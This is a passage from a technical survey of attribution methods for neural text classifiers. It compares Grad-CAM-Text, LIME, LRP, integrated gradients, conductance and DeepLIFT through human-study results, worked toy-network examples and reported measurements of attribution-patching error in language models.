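On reviews, the differences between LIME, Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees were not statistically significant. On abstracts, LIME was significantly better than Grad-CAM-Text. Random phrases did much better on abstracts than random words, which scored 0.07. A few consecutive words from a physics abstract can reveal its subject even when chosen at random. The long phrases that Grad-CAM-Text tends to select may have given it a similar advantage, though LIME scored higher with single words.

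The results were much weaker when participants had to identify the worse of two classifiers. For the reviews, the researchers stopped training the worse classifier after one pass through the data, which left it with a macro F1 of 0.81, against 0.90 for the better one. Participants saw the same review twice, once with each classifier's top evidence highlighted, and chose the more reasonable classifier. Both classifiers had predicted the same class, so participants could only compare the highlighting.

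Grad-CAM-Text had the highest average on reviews, but at only 0.07 it was not significantly better than the two random baselines, which both averaged 0.02. Participants hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.05. On abstracts, where the poor classifier had learned from a narrow range of subtopics, Grad-CAM-Text averaged −0.03 and LRP with phrases had the highest average, 0.12.

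In the remaining task, participants guessed the true class of texts for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain, with a probability below 0.7. They saw the predicted class, the probabilities, and three words or phrases for and three against the prediction, but not the text itself. Grad-CAM-Text's average score was 0.05 on reviews and 0.06 on abstracts.

On reviews, participants who saw Grad-CAM-Text's phrases scored an average of 0.51 when the classifier was right and −0.42 when it was wrong. Those who saw random words scored 0.53 and −0.43. A person who always accepted the prediction with the same confidence would average zero overall, because half the predictions were wrong. Participants seem to have relied mostly on the predicted class and its probability, and rarely to have overruled a mistake because of the phrases.

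### What a correct guess measures

In the guessing task, Grad-CAM-Text scored as well on misclassified reviews as on the rest. If it had simply picked out the most striking phrases, participants would often have guessed the true class of a misclassified review, which counted as a wrong answer. Its phrases therefore depend on the class being explained. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this property class discrimination and suggest that the method inherits it from Grad-CAM.

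But a method could do well on this task without any information about how the classifier works. A program that receives only the text and the predicted class could look for words such as "broken" and "refund" when the class is "negative", and words such as "perfect" when it is "positive". People would easily guess the class from these words, and most misclassified reviews that mention both good and bad points would contain suitable words too. The program's explanations would be plausible and class-discriminative but unrelated to the classifier's features.

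A faithful explanation could also do badly on this task. For the newsgroup classifier that Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues later repaired, an accurate explanation would list "Keith" as evidence of atheism, but someone who saw only that name would not know which class to choose. A method can therefore score higher by leaving out such words, even though explanations are supposed to reveal this kind of fault.

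LRP's results show how hard it is to infer faithfulness from such scores. Its phrases were much less convincing for misclassified reviews than for correctly classified ones. LRP could be picking the wrong phrases, or it could be picking the right ones and the classifier's reasons for its mistakes are poor. In one of the uncertain cases, the classifier labelled a computer science abstract as physics, and LRP gave "armed bandit settings with" as evidence for physics. The phrase comes from a topic in machine learning, so the participant confidently chose computer science. The participant's correct answer doesn't show whether the phrase had contributed to the classifier's choice of physics.

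Participants' preferences also depended on factors unrelated to the classifiers. When they compared two classifiers, they tended to prefer the one with more highlighted text. Some said they marked down evidence that crossed a sentence boundary, such as "algorithm. In this paper". A filter can respond to a sequence like that, so tidying it up would make the explanation easier to read but less accurate.

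The experiment measured how useful explanations are to people, and it is good evidence on that question. It supports using Grad-CAM-Text to show someone why a confident prediction might make sense. It gives much less support for using the method to find a bad classifier, and it provides almost no evidence about whether a particular Ek is right. Testing an Ek requires changing the feature and measuring the output.

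### Later uses and tests

Other researchers have applied Grad-CAM to text classifiers, but they usually score single tokens instead of phrases, as Grad-CAM-Text does. *Towards Grad-CAM Based Explainability in a Legal Text Processing Pipeline* (Górski, Ramakrishna and Nowosielski, 2020) uses Grad-CAM to compare kinds of word vectors in a classifier of sentences from US veterans' disability decisions. It reports the share of tokens that scored at least 15% of the highest score in the sentence, which measures how widely the scores spread but not whether they are correct. The average share was 48% with vectors from BERT and 67% with vectors from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, although the two classifiers were almost equally accurate.

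Khaleel, Qi and colleagues (2022, *IDC*) tested Grad-CAM and five other methods on a movie-review classifier. They compared the words each method marked as important with an automatically generated list of important words for each class. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.58 for Grad-CAM, 0.59 for LRP and 0.33 for a saliency map, which uses the gradient without multiplying it by the feature values.

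The test was not neutral, because the list came from gradients multiplied by feature values in a similar network. Khaleel and colleagues also made a list from word counts alone. Agreement with this list was lower, at 0.25 for both Grad-CAM and LRP and 0.17 for the saliency map, but the methods ranked in much the same order. Grad-CAM's advantage over plain gradients therefore probably doesn't come only from how they built the first list. But word counts show which words separate the classes in the data, and a classifier may use others. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had raised the same objection to comparing explanations with words chosen by human experts, because a mismatch may mean only that the model does not classify text the way people do.

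Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2024) ran a test closer to faithfulness in *SIDU-TXT*. Their movie-review classifier had 128 filters, average pooling and a hidden layer of 64 ReLU units, which gave it a nonlinear head like the one that motivated Grad-CAM-Text. Because the pooling was an average, Grad-CAM lost nothing by averaging its gradients over positions. For 100 reviews, the researchers deleted words from most to least important by setting their vectors to zero, recorded how the classifier's score changed, and measured the area under each curve. A smaller area means that the score fell sooner, as it should if the first words deleted were the ones that mattered.

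Grad-CAM's average area was 0.207, LIME's was 0.243, and SIDU-TXT's, the researchers' own method, was 0.154. In the reverse test, where they added words in order of importance and a larger area is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.431, LIME 0.423 and SIDU-TXT 0.551. LIME did slightly worse than Grad-CAM in both tests, although it had done at least as well as Grad-CAM-Text when people guessed predictions. This change of order is not strong evidence about either method, because the classifiers and versions of Grad-CAM were different and Jahromi and colleagues give only averages. It fits the view that tests with people measure something different from tests that add or remove words.

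SIDU-TXT's lead should also be treated with some caution. It weights groups of words by running the classifier on texts with the other words blanked out, which is close to what the test does. This gives it an advantage over a method that relies on a derivative at the original text.

Jahromi and colleagues also showed legal experts Grad-CAM and SIDU-TXT explanations of a classifier that predicted the outcomes of Danish asylum cases. The two methods performed about equally well, and neither fully met the experts' expectations. As with the guessing task, the experts' verdict depends on the classifier as well as the explanation. If the classifier relies on legally irrelevant phrases, a lawyer should find a faithful explanation unsatisfactory.

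## When does gradient times activation differ from the effect of removing a feature?

Gradient times activation estimates the effect of removing a feature without running the network again. It multiplies the slope of the output at the feature's current value by the distance to the baseline, which gives the right answer if the slope is constant over that distance. Otherwise the score can be too large, too small, zero for a feature that matters, or the wrong sign. But removing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter, so a difference between the two results doesn't always mean the gradient score is wrong.

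### The score as a first-order estimate

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives at that point. If we keep only the first derivative, the output with feature k at its baseline b is

y(v with vk = b) ≈ y(v) + (b − vk)·∂y/∂vk

Subtracting this from y(v) gives an estimate of the removal effect:

removal effect of k ≈ (vk − b)·∂y/∂vk

With a baseline of zero, the right-hand side is gradient times activation.

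Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used this derivation to choose which feature maps to delete from an image classifier. They ranked the maps by the absolute value of gradient times activation, with the classifier's training loss as y. Measuring the effect of each deletion exactly would have required a separate evaluation for each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, and another round of evaluations after every deletion.

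The estimate leaves out a remainder. If the head is smooth, the full formula is

removal effect of k = (vk − b)·∂y/∂vk − ½·(vk − b)²·y″(ξ)

where y″ is the second derivative of the output with respect to the feature and ξ is some value between b and vk. The error grows with the square of the distance to the baseline, so doubling a feature's value roughly quadruples the error if the curvature stays similar.

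Molchanov and colleagues ignored the remainder, mainly because it is expensive to compute but also because ReLUs tend to make the second derivative small. In a head of linear layers and ReLUs, the second derivative is in fact zero except where a unit switches on or off, and there it doesn't exist. All of the error comes from those switches. Another formula covers both kinds of head:

removal effect of k = (vk − b) · (average of ∂y/∂vk over all values from b to vk)

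The gradient score replaces this average with the derivative at one end of the range. It is therefore exact if the head is linear in vk between the actual value and the baseline, with the other features held fixed. If the derivative changes along the way, the score equals the effect of removing the feature only if the changes cancel out. Where the gradient is taken also matters in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that gradients taken halfway through a change come close to the change's true effect.

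Balduzzi and Ghifary show that a ReLU network's output is the sum of two terms: a unit's activation times the output's derivative with respect to that unit, and whatever reaches the output along active paths that avoid the unit. Gradient times activation is therefore exactly what the output would lose if the feature fell to zero while every ReLU stayed in its current state. Actually removing the feature can change the ReLUs' states, so the effect can differ.

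### Removal effects in the example network

The toy network computes y = 2·ReLU(v1 − v2) + ReLU(v2 + v3 − 1). For "not good food, slow service", the features are 2, 1 and 0.5 and the logit for "negative" is 2.5. Setting each feature to zero in turn gives these results:

| Phrase | Gradient score | Logit after removal | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| good food | −1 | 4 | −1.5 |
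| slow service | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

The gradient score for "not good" is twice the removal effect. As v1 falls from 2 to 1, the logit falls by 2, which matches the derivative. At v1 = 1 the first ReLU switches off, and lowering v1 further doesn't change the logit. The gradient score applies the starting slope all the way from 2 to 0, so it is larger than the whole logit.

"Good food" affects the logit through both hidden units. Removing it raises the first unit from 1 to 2, which adds 2 to the logit, as the derivative predicts. The derivative also predicts a loss of 1 through the second unit, but that unit starts at 0.5 and reaches zero when v2 has fallen halfway, so the loss is only 0.5. The logit therefore rises by 1.5 instead of the predicted 1.

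The two numbers agree for "slow service" because the input to the second ReLU reaches zero exactly when v3 does, so the unit doesn't switch off early. If v2 were 0.9 instead of 1, the unit would switch off before v3 reached zero, and the removal effect would be 0.4, compared with a gradient score of 0.5.

If removing a feature switches on a unit, the removal effect can have the opposite sign from the gradient score. If "good food" had a value of 3 instead of 1, the first ReLU would be off, because 2 − 3 is negative, and the only active path from "good food" would be the positive one through the second unit. Its gradient score would be 1·3 = 3, which looks like strong evidence for a negative review. But removing it would switch the first unit on and the second off, raising the logit from 2.5 to 4, so the removal effect would be 2.5 − 4 = −1.5.

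### When one feature is enough, or two are needed

Saturation is easiest to see with a single feature. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats an example from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there. The derivative at x = 2 is zero, so gradient times activation is also zero, although removing x would lower the output from 1 to 0.

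A smooth function can have the same problem. In a numerical example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), removing the feature changes the output by 0.993, but the derivative at the feature's current value, 1, is only 0.034. Any method that uses only the function's behaviour very close to the input can have this problem.

Well-trained networks can saturate. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled photographs down towards black and found that, for most of them, an accurate image classifier was already saturated at a fifth of the original brightness. The gradients flattened after the network had learned the features well, when the input was far from the decision boundary. One remedy is to average gradients along the path from the baseline, a method that *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) found much more resistant to saturation.

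With one saturated feature, removal gives the right answer but the gradient doesn't. With two features, both methods can fail. For example, when features a and b are both 1, either is enough for the full output of a head that computes min(1, a + b), while both are necessary for any output from one that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5).

| Head | Output | Gradient score of each | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both |
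|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first head might belong to a classifier that treats a review as negative if it mentions either slow service or rude staff. When a review mentions both, a small change to either feature leaves the output at its maximum, so both gradients are zero. Removing one feature also changes nothing, because the other is enough. The output changes only when both are removed. Removing them one after the other still gives them unequal credit, because the whole change is attributed to whichever feature is removed second.

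*Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* (2023) uses this kind of redundancy to argue against plain gradients, but it is just as much a problem for removing single features. A score of zero correctly shows that the output would not change without this one feature, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the network uses the feature.

In the second head, each gradient score is 1, so the scores add up to 2, four times the output. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe gradient times activation as a linear projection that can overshoot in this way. Removing either feature lowers the output from 0.5 to zero, so the removal effects add up to twice the output. Both features are necessary, but their removal effects can't serve as shares of the output. Nor can they in the toy network, where the removal effects add up to 2 − 1.5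 + 0.5 = 1, but the logit is 2.5 and would be zero without any of the features.

Thresholds also make gradient scores unstable. *Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* gives the example y = max(0, x − 5), whose derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 5. If x rises from 4.99 to 5.01, gradient times activation jumps from 0 to 5.01, while the effect of removing x rises only from 0 to 0.01. Two nearly identical texts could get very different gradient scores for the same phrase.

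### Removal is not a neutral standard

Removing features one at a time also misses redundancy, so a test that treats the results as the correct answer favours scores with the same weakness. Dhamdhere and colleagues ran such a test on 100 photographs. They took the ten filters that each method ranked highest, switched these off one at a time and recorded the drop in the logit. The drops had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance, their own method, which uses gradients from a whole path of inputs. They argued that the test "artifactually" favours gradient times activation because removing filters one by one is close to computing a gradient.

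The researchers have a reason to favor that explanation, since their method performed worse, but the redundancy example supports it. If two filters were interchangeable, a method that gave both a high score would do badly on this test, and a method that gave both zero would do well.

The problem may matter especially for text classifiers. Dhamdhere and colleagues also studied a convolutional network of Kim's design, trained on reviews. They found that a relatively large number of filters influenced every prediction and concluded that the network was redundant. In the image network, by contrast, switching off an average of 3.7 high-scoring filters was enough to change the predicted label.

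Tests that remove several features at once don't necessarily solve this. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) used images with two patches, either of which was enough for the prediction, and counted a method as correct if it gave importance to both. One method, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to highlight only one patch. Most other methods highlighted both, but some of them also highlighted features that had no effect, so highlighting both patches didn't prove that a method had detected the redundancy.

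### How large the error is in practice

Early pruning research gave mixed evidence about first-order estimates. *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network* (2017) removed neurons from small networks with sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at large positive and negative inputs. First-order estimates poorly predicted which neurons could be removed with little harm. Second-order estimates were better, but still much less accurate than removing each neuron and measuring the result. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found significant agreement between first-order estimates and true importance in a range of deep networks. The difference may come partly from the sigmoid units and partly from network size, since a single neuron matters more in a small network.

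More recent measurements come from attribution patching in language models. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing an internal value, often with the value from another text, by multiplying the change in the value by the gradient. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is the same as gradient times activation.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared such estimates with the exact effects, mostly for attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. With activations replaced by zero, the median error was between 9% and 19% of the true effect in five combinations of model and task.

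The error was larger for some of the components that mattered most. With other replacements, Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. This average ranged from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. The median error can therefore be low even when errors for the top-ranked components are large.

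The error also depends on whether the feature comes before or after a nonlinearity. For individual neurons, the median error was 33% to 35% when the researchers changed the value going into the neuron's activation function, but 4% to 6% when they changed the value coming out. This favors Grad-CAM-Text, which takes its features after the ReLU and the pooling.

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the rest of the network, not from the changed neuron's own activation function. In their measurements, the curvature of that function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network's output. Their neuron results only partly fit this conclusion, because starting after the activation function removes most of the error, which suggests that the function matters a good deal.

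The estimates were far more accurate for sparse autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 and found correlations above 0.999 between estimated and exact effects. Each feature is usually a small part of the model's internal state, so changing it alters that state only slightly, and the estimate's error shrinks faster than the size of the change.

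Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, shifted the internal states of four language models along the directions of individual features and found that the gradient estimate became less accurate as the shift grew. When the shift was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate in 4% to 24% of cases, depending on the model. When the shift was five times as large, this happened in 65% to 74% of cases.

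Setting a feature to zero changes it by no more than its own activation, so removals fall in the milder part of this range. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of the cases where the output changed.

Averaging over many texts doesn't reliably cancel the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that many components' errors on one text have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur from text to text. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. These patterns make the errors partly correctable. On a factual completion task, Zhang and colleagues measured the exact effects on a few texts and used them to correct the average scores on others, cutting the error by 75% to 79%.

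### Zero or an average as the baseline

If the baseline is zero, a feature whose value is zero has a score of zero, because the score is the derivative times the value. Its removal effect is also zero, so neither measure can show that the absence of a phrase affected the decision.

Using an average baseline can give a nonzero score to a feature whose value is 0. Suppose a review has feature values of 2 for "not good", 1.5 for "good food" and 0 for "slow service", and that "slow service" averages 0.2 over all reviews. The toy network's logit is 1.5, and raising "slow service" to its average would raise the logit to 1.7. The score is (0 − 0.2)·1 = −0.2, which matches the effect, 1.5 − 1.7. The review seems slightly less negative than it would with a typical amount of complaint about the service.

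This situation is common in language models, where most features are inactive at most tokens. Guo and colleagues examined 457 feature-task pairs in Gemma-2-9B. In at least 130 of them, the feature was never active at the last token of the prompt. Setting such a feature to zero changes nothing at that token, but setting it to its average changes its activation.

The baseline also affects the size of the error, because the estimate multiplies the gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline. In the original review, if the baseline for "not good" were an average value of 0.4 instead of zero, its gradient score would fall from 4 to 2·(2 − 0.4) = 3.2. Its effect would still be 2, because the first ReLU is off at 0.4 as well as at zero.

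Replacing a feature's value with its average can be less realistic than replacing it with zero. A feature that is 2 in one review out of ten and 0 in the rest averages 0.2, a value that no review produces. Zero is the natural choice for listing the phrases in a text that support a decision, and an average is better for explaining how the text differs from a typical one.

### Logit, logit difference or probability

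A score also depends on which output it explains. Besides a single logit or the difference between two, that output can be a probability. A probability takes all the classes into account, but its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain. With two classes,

∂p/∂vk = p·(1 − p) · ∂(logit difference)/∂vk

The factor p·(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Suppose the toy network's other logit is fixed at zero. The probability of "negative" is then 0.924, the factor is 0.07, and "not good" has a gradient score of 0.28 instead of 4. If something else in the review raised the logit by 5, the probability would be 0.9994 and the score would drop to about 0.002, although "not good" would still affect the logit as before. Removing "not good" would also change the probability less, by about 0.004 instead of 0.30.

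With two classes, the factor is the same for every feature in a text, so it changes comparisons between texts but not the ranking of features within one. An average of probability scores over many texts gives most weight to uncertain predictions.

For "not good", the probability score of 0.28 is close to the removal effect of 0.30, while the logit score of 4 is twice its removal effect. This does not make the probability a better target, because the match comes from two errors that mostly cancel. The gradient overestimates the effect on the logit because a ReLU switches off, and it underestimates the effect of a large drop in the logit on the probability because the softmax is nearly flat at 0.924.

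Zhang and Wang compared the targets for 128 neurons in the last layer of the language model Pythia-410M, using the values that go into the activation function. The error was 33% for the logit, 39% for the logit difference and 41% for the probability. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap, so the meaning of a target is a better reason to choose it than the size of its error.

### Keeping, clipping or dropping the sign

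One can also take the absolute values of the scores, which are 4, 1 and 0.5 in the toy network, instead of keeping their signs or clipping negative scores as Grad-CAM-Text does.

Clipping relies on the sign of the derivative, which can differ from the sign of the removal effect. In the variant where "good food" has a value of 3, clipping keeps its score of 3 as support for "negative", even though removing the phrase makes the review look more negative. Clipping can also discard a feature that supports the class if its derivative is negative at the current value.

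Absolute values are useful for finding features that matter in either direction. Molchanov and colleagues found that they worked better than signed values for pruning. In a trained network, the derivative of the training loss averages about zero over many examples, so signed scores tend to cancel even for features that the network depends on. For each example, they averaged gradient times activation over all positions of a feature map and took the absolute value, then averaged the results over examples. A map that raised the loss in one place and lowered it in another within the same example could therefore still get a score near zero.

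## Do gradients averaged along a path give better scores?

Path methods replace the single derivative in gradient times activation with an average of derivatives at many points between the baseline and the actual values. Their scores add up to the total change in the output, and a saturated feature can get a nonzero score. But the scores aren't generally closer to the effect of removing one feature, and they can have the opposite sign from that effect.

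### Moving every feature at once

The best-known path method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They applied it to a network's inputs, but it works equally well on the hidden features that enter a head. Let v be the features of a text and b their baseline values. The method moves all the features together in a straight line from b to v and averages each feature's derivative along the line:

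path score of k = (vk − bk) · average of ∂y/∂vk at the points b + α·(v − b), for α from 0 to 1

The exact average is an integral, which gives integrated gradients its name. The effect of removing feature k has the same form, except that only feature k changes and the other features keep their actual values.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. Feature k changes at the rate vk − bk as α grows, so the output changes at the rate

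dy/dα = Σk (vk − bk) · ∂y/∂vk

Integrating both sides from α = 0 to α = 1 gives y(v) − y(b) on the left and the sum of the path scores on the right.

In the toy network, y = 2·ReLU(v1 − v2) + ReLU(v2 + v3 − 1), the features along the path from zero are 2α, α and 0.5α. The first ReLU has input α, so it is active along the whole path. The second has input 1.5α − 1, so it is active only for the last third, after α = 2/3. The average derivatives are therefore 2 for "not good", −2 + 1/3 for "good food" and 1/3 for "slow service".

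| Phrase | Gradient score | Removal effect | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| good food | −1 | −1.5 | −1.67 |
| slow service | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The path scores add up to the logit because the logit is zero when all the features are zero. But they predict the effects of removing features no better than the gradient scores do. The score for "good food" gets closer to its removal effect, the score for "slow service" gets further away, and the score for "not good" is still twice its removal effect. The absolute errors add up to 2.5 for both methods.

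"Not good" keeps its score because the first hidden unit has no bias. Multiplying all the features by the same positive α multiplies that unit's input by α, so the unit stays on. If a head of linear layers and ReLUs has no biases, every derivative stays the same along a straight path from zero, and the path score equals gradient times activation. Averaging gradients along a path from zero can therefore correct only errors that involve a bias.

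Averaging along the path doesn't reliably correct the sign either. If "good food" had a value of 3, the first unit would be off along the whole path and the second would be active for the last 5/7 of it. The path score would be positive (3 · 5/7 = 2.14), even though removing the phrase would raise the logit by 1.5.

Path scores do much better on the two heads where a pair of features a and b, both equal to 1, jointly produce the output. For min(1, a + b), the derivative is 1 until the sum reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Each feature therefore scores 0.5, whereas the gradient and the single removal both gave zero. For ReLU(a + b − 1.5), the unit is active for only the last quarter of the path, so each feature scores 0.25 and the two scores add up to the output, 0.5. The gradient scores added up to 2 and the removal effects to 1.

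No set of scores can predict every removal in such a head. With min(1, a + b), scores that are right about the single removals must both be zero, so they can't add up to 1, the drop in output when both features are removed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that none of the five methods they compared can be right for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly. In their tests, single removals best identified the few most important features but predicted the effect of removing a group less accurately as the group grew. They recommend integrated gradients for measuring the joint effects of many features. On a shallow classifier of movie reviews, all the methods agreed because the model was almost linear.

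### Many paths give complete scores

A straight line is only one possible path from the baseline to the features. For min(1, a + b), raising a first and b second gives all the credit to a, and the scores still add up to 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists path methods that all preserve completeness but can highlight different features.

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2) with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. On the straight path from zero, x1 is always smaller, so it gets the full score of 1 and x2 gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be raised gives each 0.5. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". But with the straight path, a small change in the inputs can move all the credit from one feature to the other. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1.01, x1 gets all of it, while at x1 = 1.01 and x2 = 1, x2 does. Path averaging removes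 the jump in a single feature's score at a threshold, but it doesn't remove this jump between features.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued from axioms that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness and three other properties, and that the straight path is the only one that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. The first claim came from the economics of cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, show that it doesn't carry over to neural networks if, as in cost sharing, each variable may move in only one direction along a path. In cost sharing, more demand never lowers the total cost, but more of a feature can lower a network's output. They show that the claim does hold if they add the axiom that no feature may have a negative score when moving any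 feature towards its actual value never lowers the output.

### Starting the path at the words

A path can also start at the word vectors. Sundararajan and colleagues did this with a question classifier of Kim's design and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. Dhamdhere and colleagues carried the idea over to hidden features with conductance, the part of the words' integrated gradients that flows through a given feature. Let x be the numbers in the word vectors and x′ their baseline, usually all zeros:

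conductance of k = Σi (xi − x′i) · average over α of [∂y/∂vk · ∂vk/∂xi]

If every route from the words to the output passes through the layer, the chain rule gives Σk ∂y/∂vk · ∂vk/∂xi = ∂y/∂xi. The layer's conductances therefore add up to the sum of the words' integrated gradients, which is the output minus its value at the baseline, so conductance is complete at every such layer.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Moving the sum over i inside the average leaves Σi (xi − x′i) · ∂vk/∂xi, which is the rate at which feature k changes as the words move along their path. So

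conductance of k = ∫ ∂y/∂vk · dvk/dα dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

A feature's total conductance is thus the path-integrated gradient at the hidden layer, along the path the features follow as the word vectors grow. One computes it by multiplying the derivative at each step by the change in the feature since the last step, then adding the products. Dhamdhere and colleagues had used the longer formula, which scaled so badly that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

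The features don't have to follow a straight path. Suppose that in the toy network the words "slow service" contribute 1 to their filter, which has a bias of −0.5. As the word vectors grow from zero, v3 stays at zero until α = 0.5 and then rises to 0.5. If the other two filters have no bias, v1 and v2 rise steadily to 2 and 1. The second hidden unit now switches on at α = 0.75, and the conductances are 4, −1.75 and 0.25. They still add up to 2.5, but two of them differ from the scores on the straight path.

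In a network of Kim's design with ReLU filters and zero word vectors as the baseline, only the filters' biases can bend the path of the hidden features. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, a filter's score for a window is α times the words' contribution plus the bias, so max-pooling selects the same window along the whole path. Hidden features can change less regularly in deeper networks. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a hidden feature may rise and fall along the path, which can give it a nonzero conductance even if it ends at its starting value.

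Internal influence, from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, averages the derivative without multiplying it by any change in the feature. On the straight path in the toy network, its values are 2, −1.67 and 0.33. It measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a unit that falls from 0 to −1 and lowers the output. Its internal influence is +1, but its conductance is −1.

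Leino and colleagues also intended the average for other purposes, such as finding the units that matter for a class across many images. They kept only the most influential units in one layer of an image classifier and used the reduced network to recognise one class. For chainsaws, this raised the share of images recognised from 14% to 71%, compared with 21% when they chose the units by activation. Precision was perfect in every case. They picked the number of units that worked best, which makes the gain look somewhat larger, but they did the same for the units chosen by activation.

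The name "integrated gradients" now covers several of these calculations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls conductance arguably the most principled version for hidden values, but recent benchmarks use close variants, including one that changes the hidden values directly instead of the inputs. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) changes one neuron's activation and holds the others fixed, which is the path that corresponds to removing that neuron. Similar choices arise for sparse autoencoder features, so comparing two such scores requires knowing which values each method changed.

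### Ratios in place of derivatives

DeepLIFT gets much the same result without averaging gradients along a path. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. The method runs the network on the actual input and on the baseline, then works backwards as if computing a gradient. At each nonlinearity, its basic rule, Rescale, replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input.

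In the toy network, the first ReLU's input and output both rise by 1, so the ratio is 1. The second ReLU's input rises from −1 to 0.5 and its output from 0 to 0.5, so the ratio is 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. These ratios equal the average slopes along the straight path, so DeepLIFT gives the same scores as path averaging (4, −1.67 and 0.17). The two methods always give the same scores for a head with one hidden layer and a linear output, because each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate along the path.

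With more layers, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients can give different scores, because the average of a product of slopes isn't the product of the averages. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes the Rescale rule as integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores correlate very highly in practice, except in networks that multiply features together.

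Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output's value over the inputs instead of measuring how the output changes with them. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start with the output and divide it among the previous layer's units in proportion to what each unit passed forward. They repeat this down to the input, keeping the total the same at every layer. *What is relevant in a text document?* applies LRP to a convolutional text classifier.

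Ancona and colleagues show that a common version of LRP amounts to replacing each derivative with the unit's output divided by its input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the derivative, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. This version of LRP therefore gives the same scores as gradient times activation, which are 4, −1 and 0.5 in the toy network. Their total again differs from the logit because of the second unit's bias.

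DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, for features that cancel each other out. It treats the positive and negative inputs to a unit separately and averages their effects over the two orders in which they can be added. For min(x1, x2), it gives both features equal credit. In the toy network, the scores become 3, −0.67 and 0.17, which is another complete set. The score for "not good" moves closer to its removal effect of 2.

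Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje tested the rules on artificial DNA sequences in which they planted two short patterns. One task was to recognise sequences that contained both. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule sometimes gave a clearly present pattern a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this.

Ratios have a theoretical drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function but get different scores from DeepLIFT and LRP. Path scores depend only on the function from the features to the output, so they can't differ in this way.

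### The experiments of 2018

Dhamdhere and colleagues made their case for conductance partly with two familiar failures of gradient times activation: a saturated unit, min(y, 1), and a unit just above its threshold, max(y − 1, 0). Conductance matches the change in the output in both. (Their 2018 preprint misprints both examples, with max in place of min in the first and an input just below the threshold in the second.)

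They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier of Kim's design. It had 64 filters for each window width from three to six words, and after max-pooling the 256 features fed a layer of 10 neurons. The researchers removed filters one at a time and compared the change in the output with four scores. These are the average correlations over 100 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review sentences:

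| Score | Correlation with removal effects |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.88 |
| Activation alone | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | −0.43 |

Activation does badly as a score because a ReLU feature is never negative, even though its effect can be. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute internal influence's poor results to its missing scaling factors. One of these factors, the word vector, is mostly negative.

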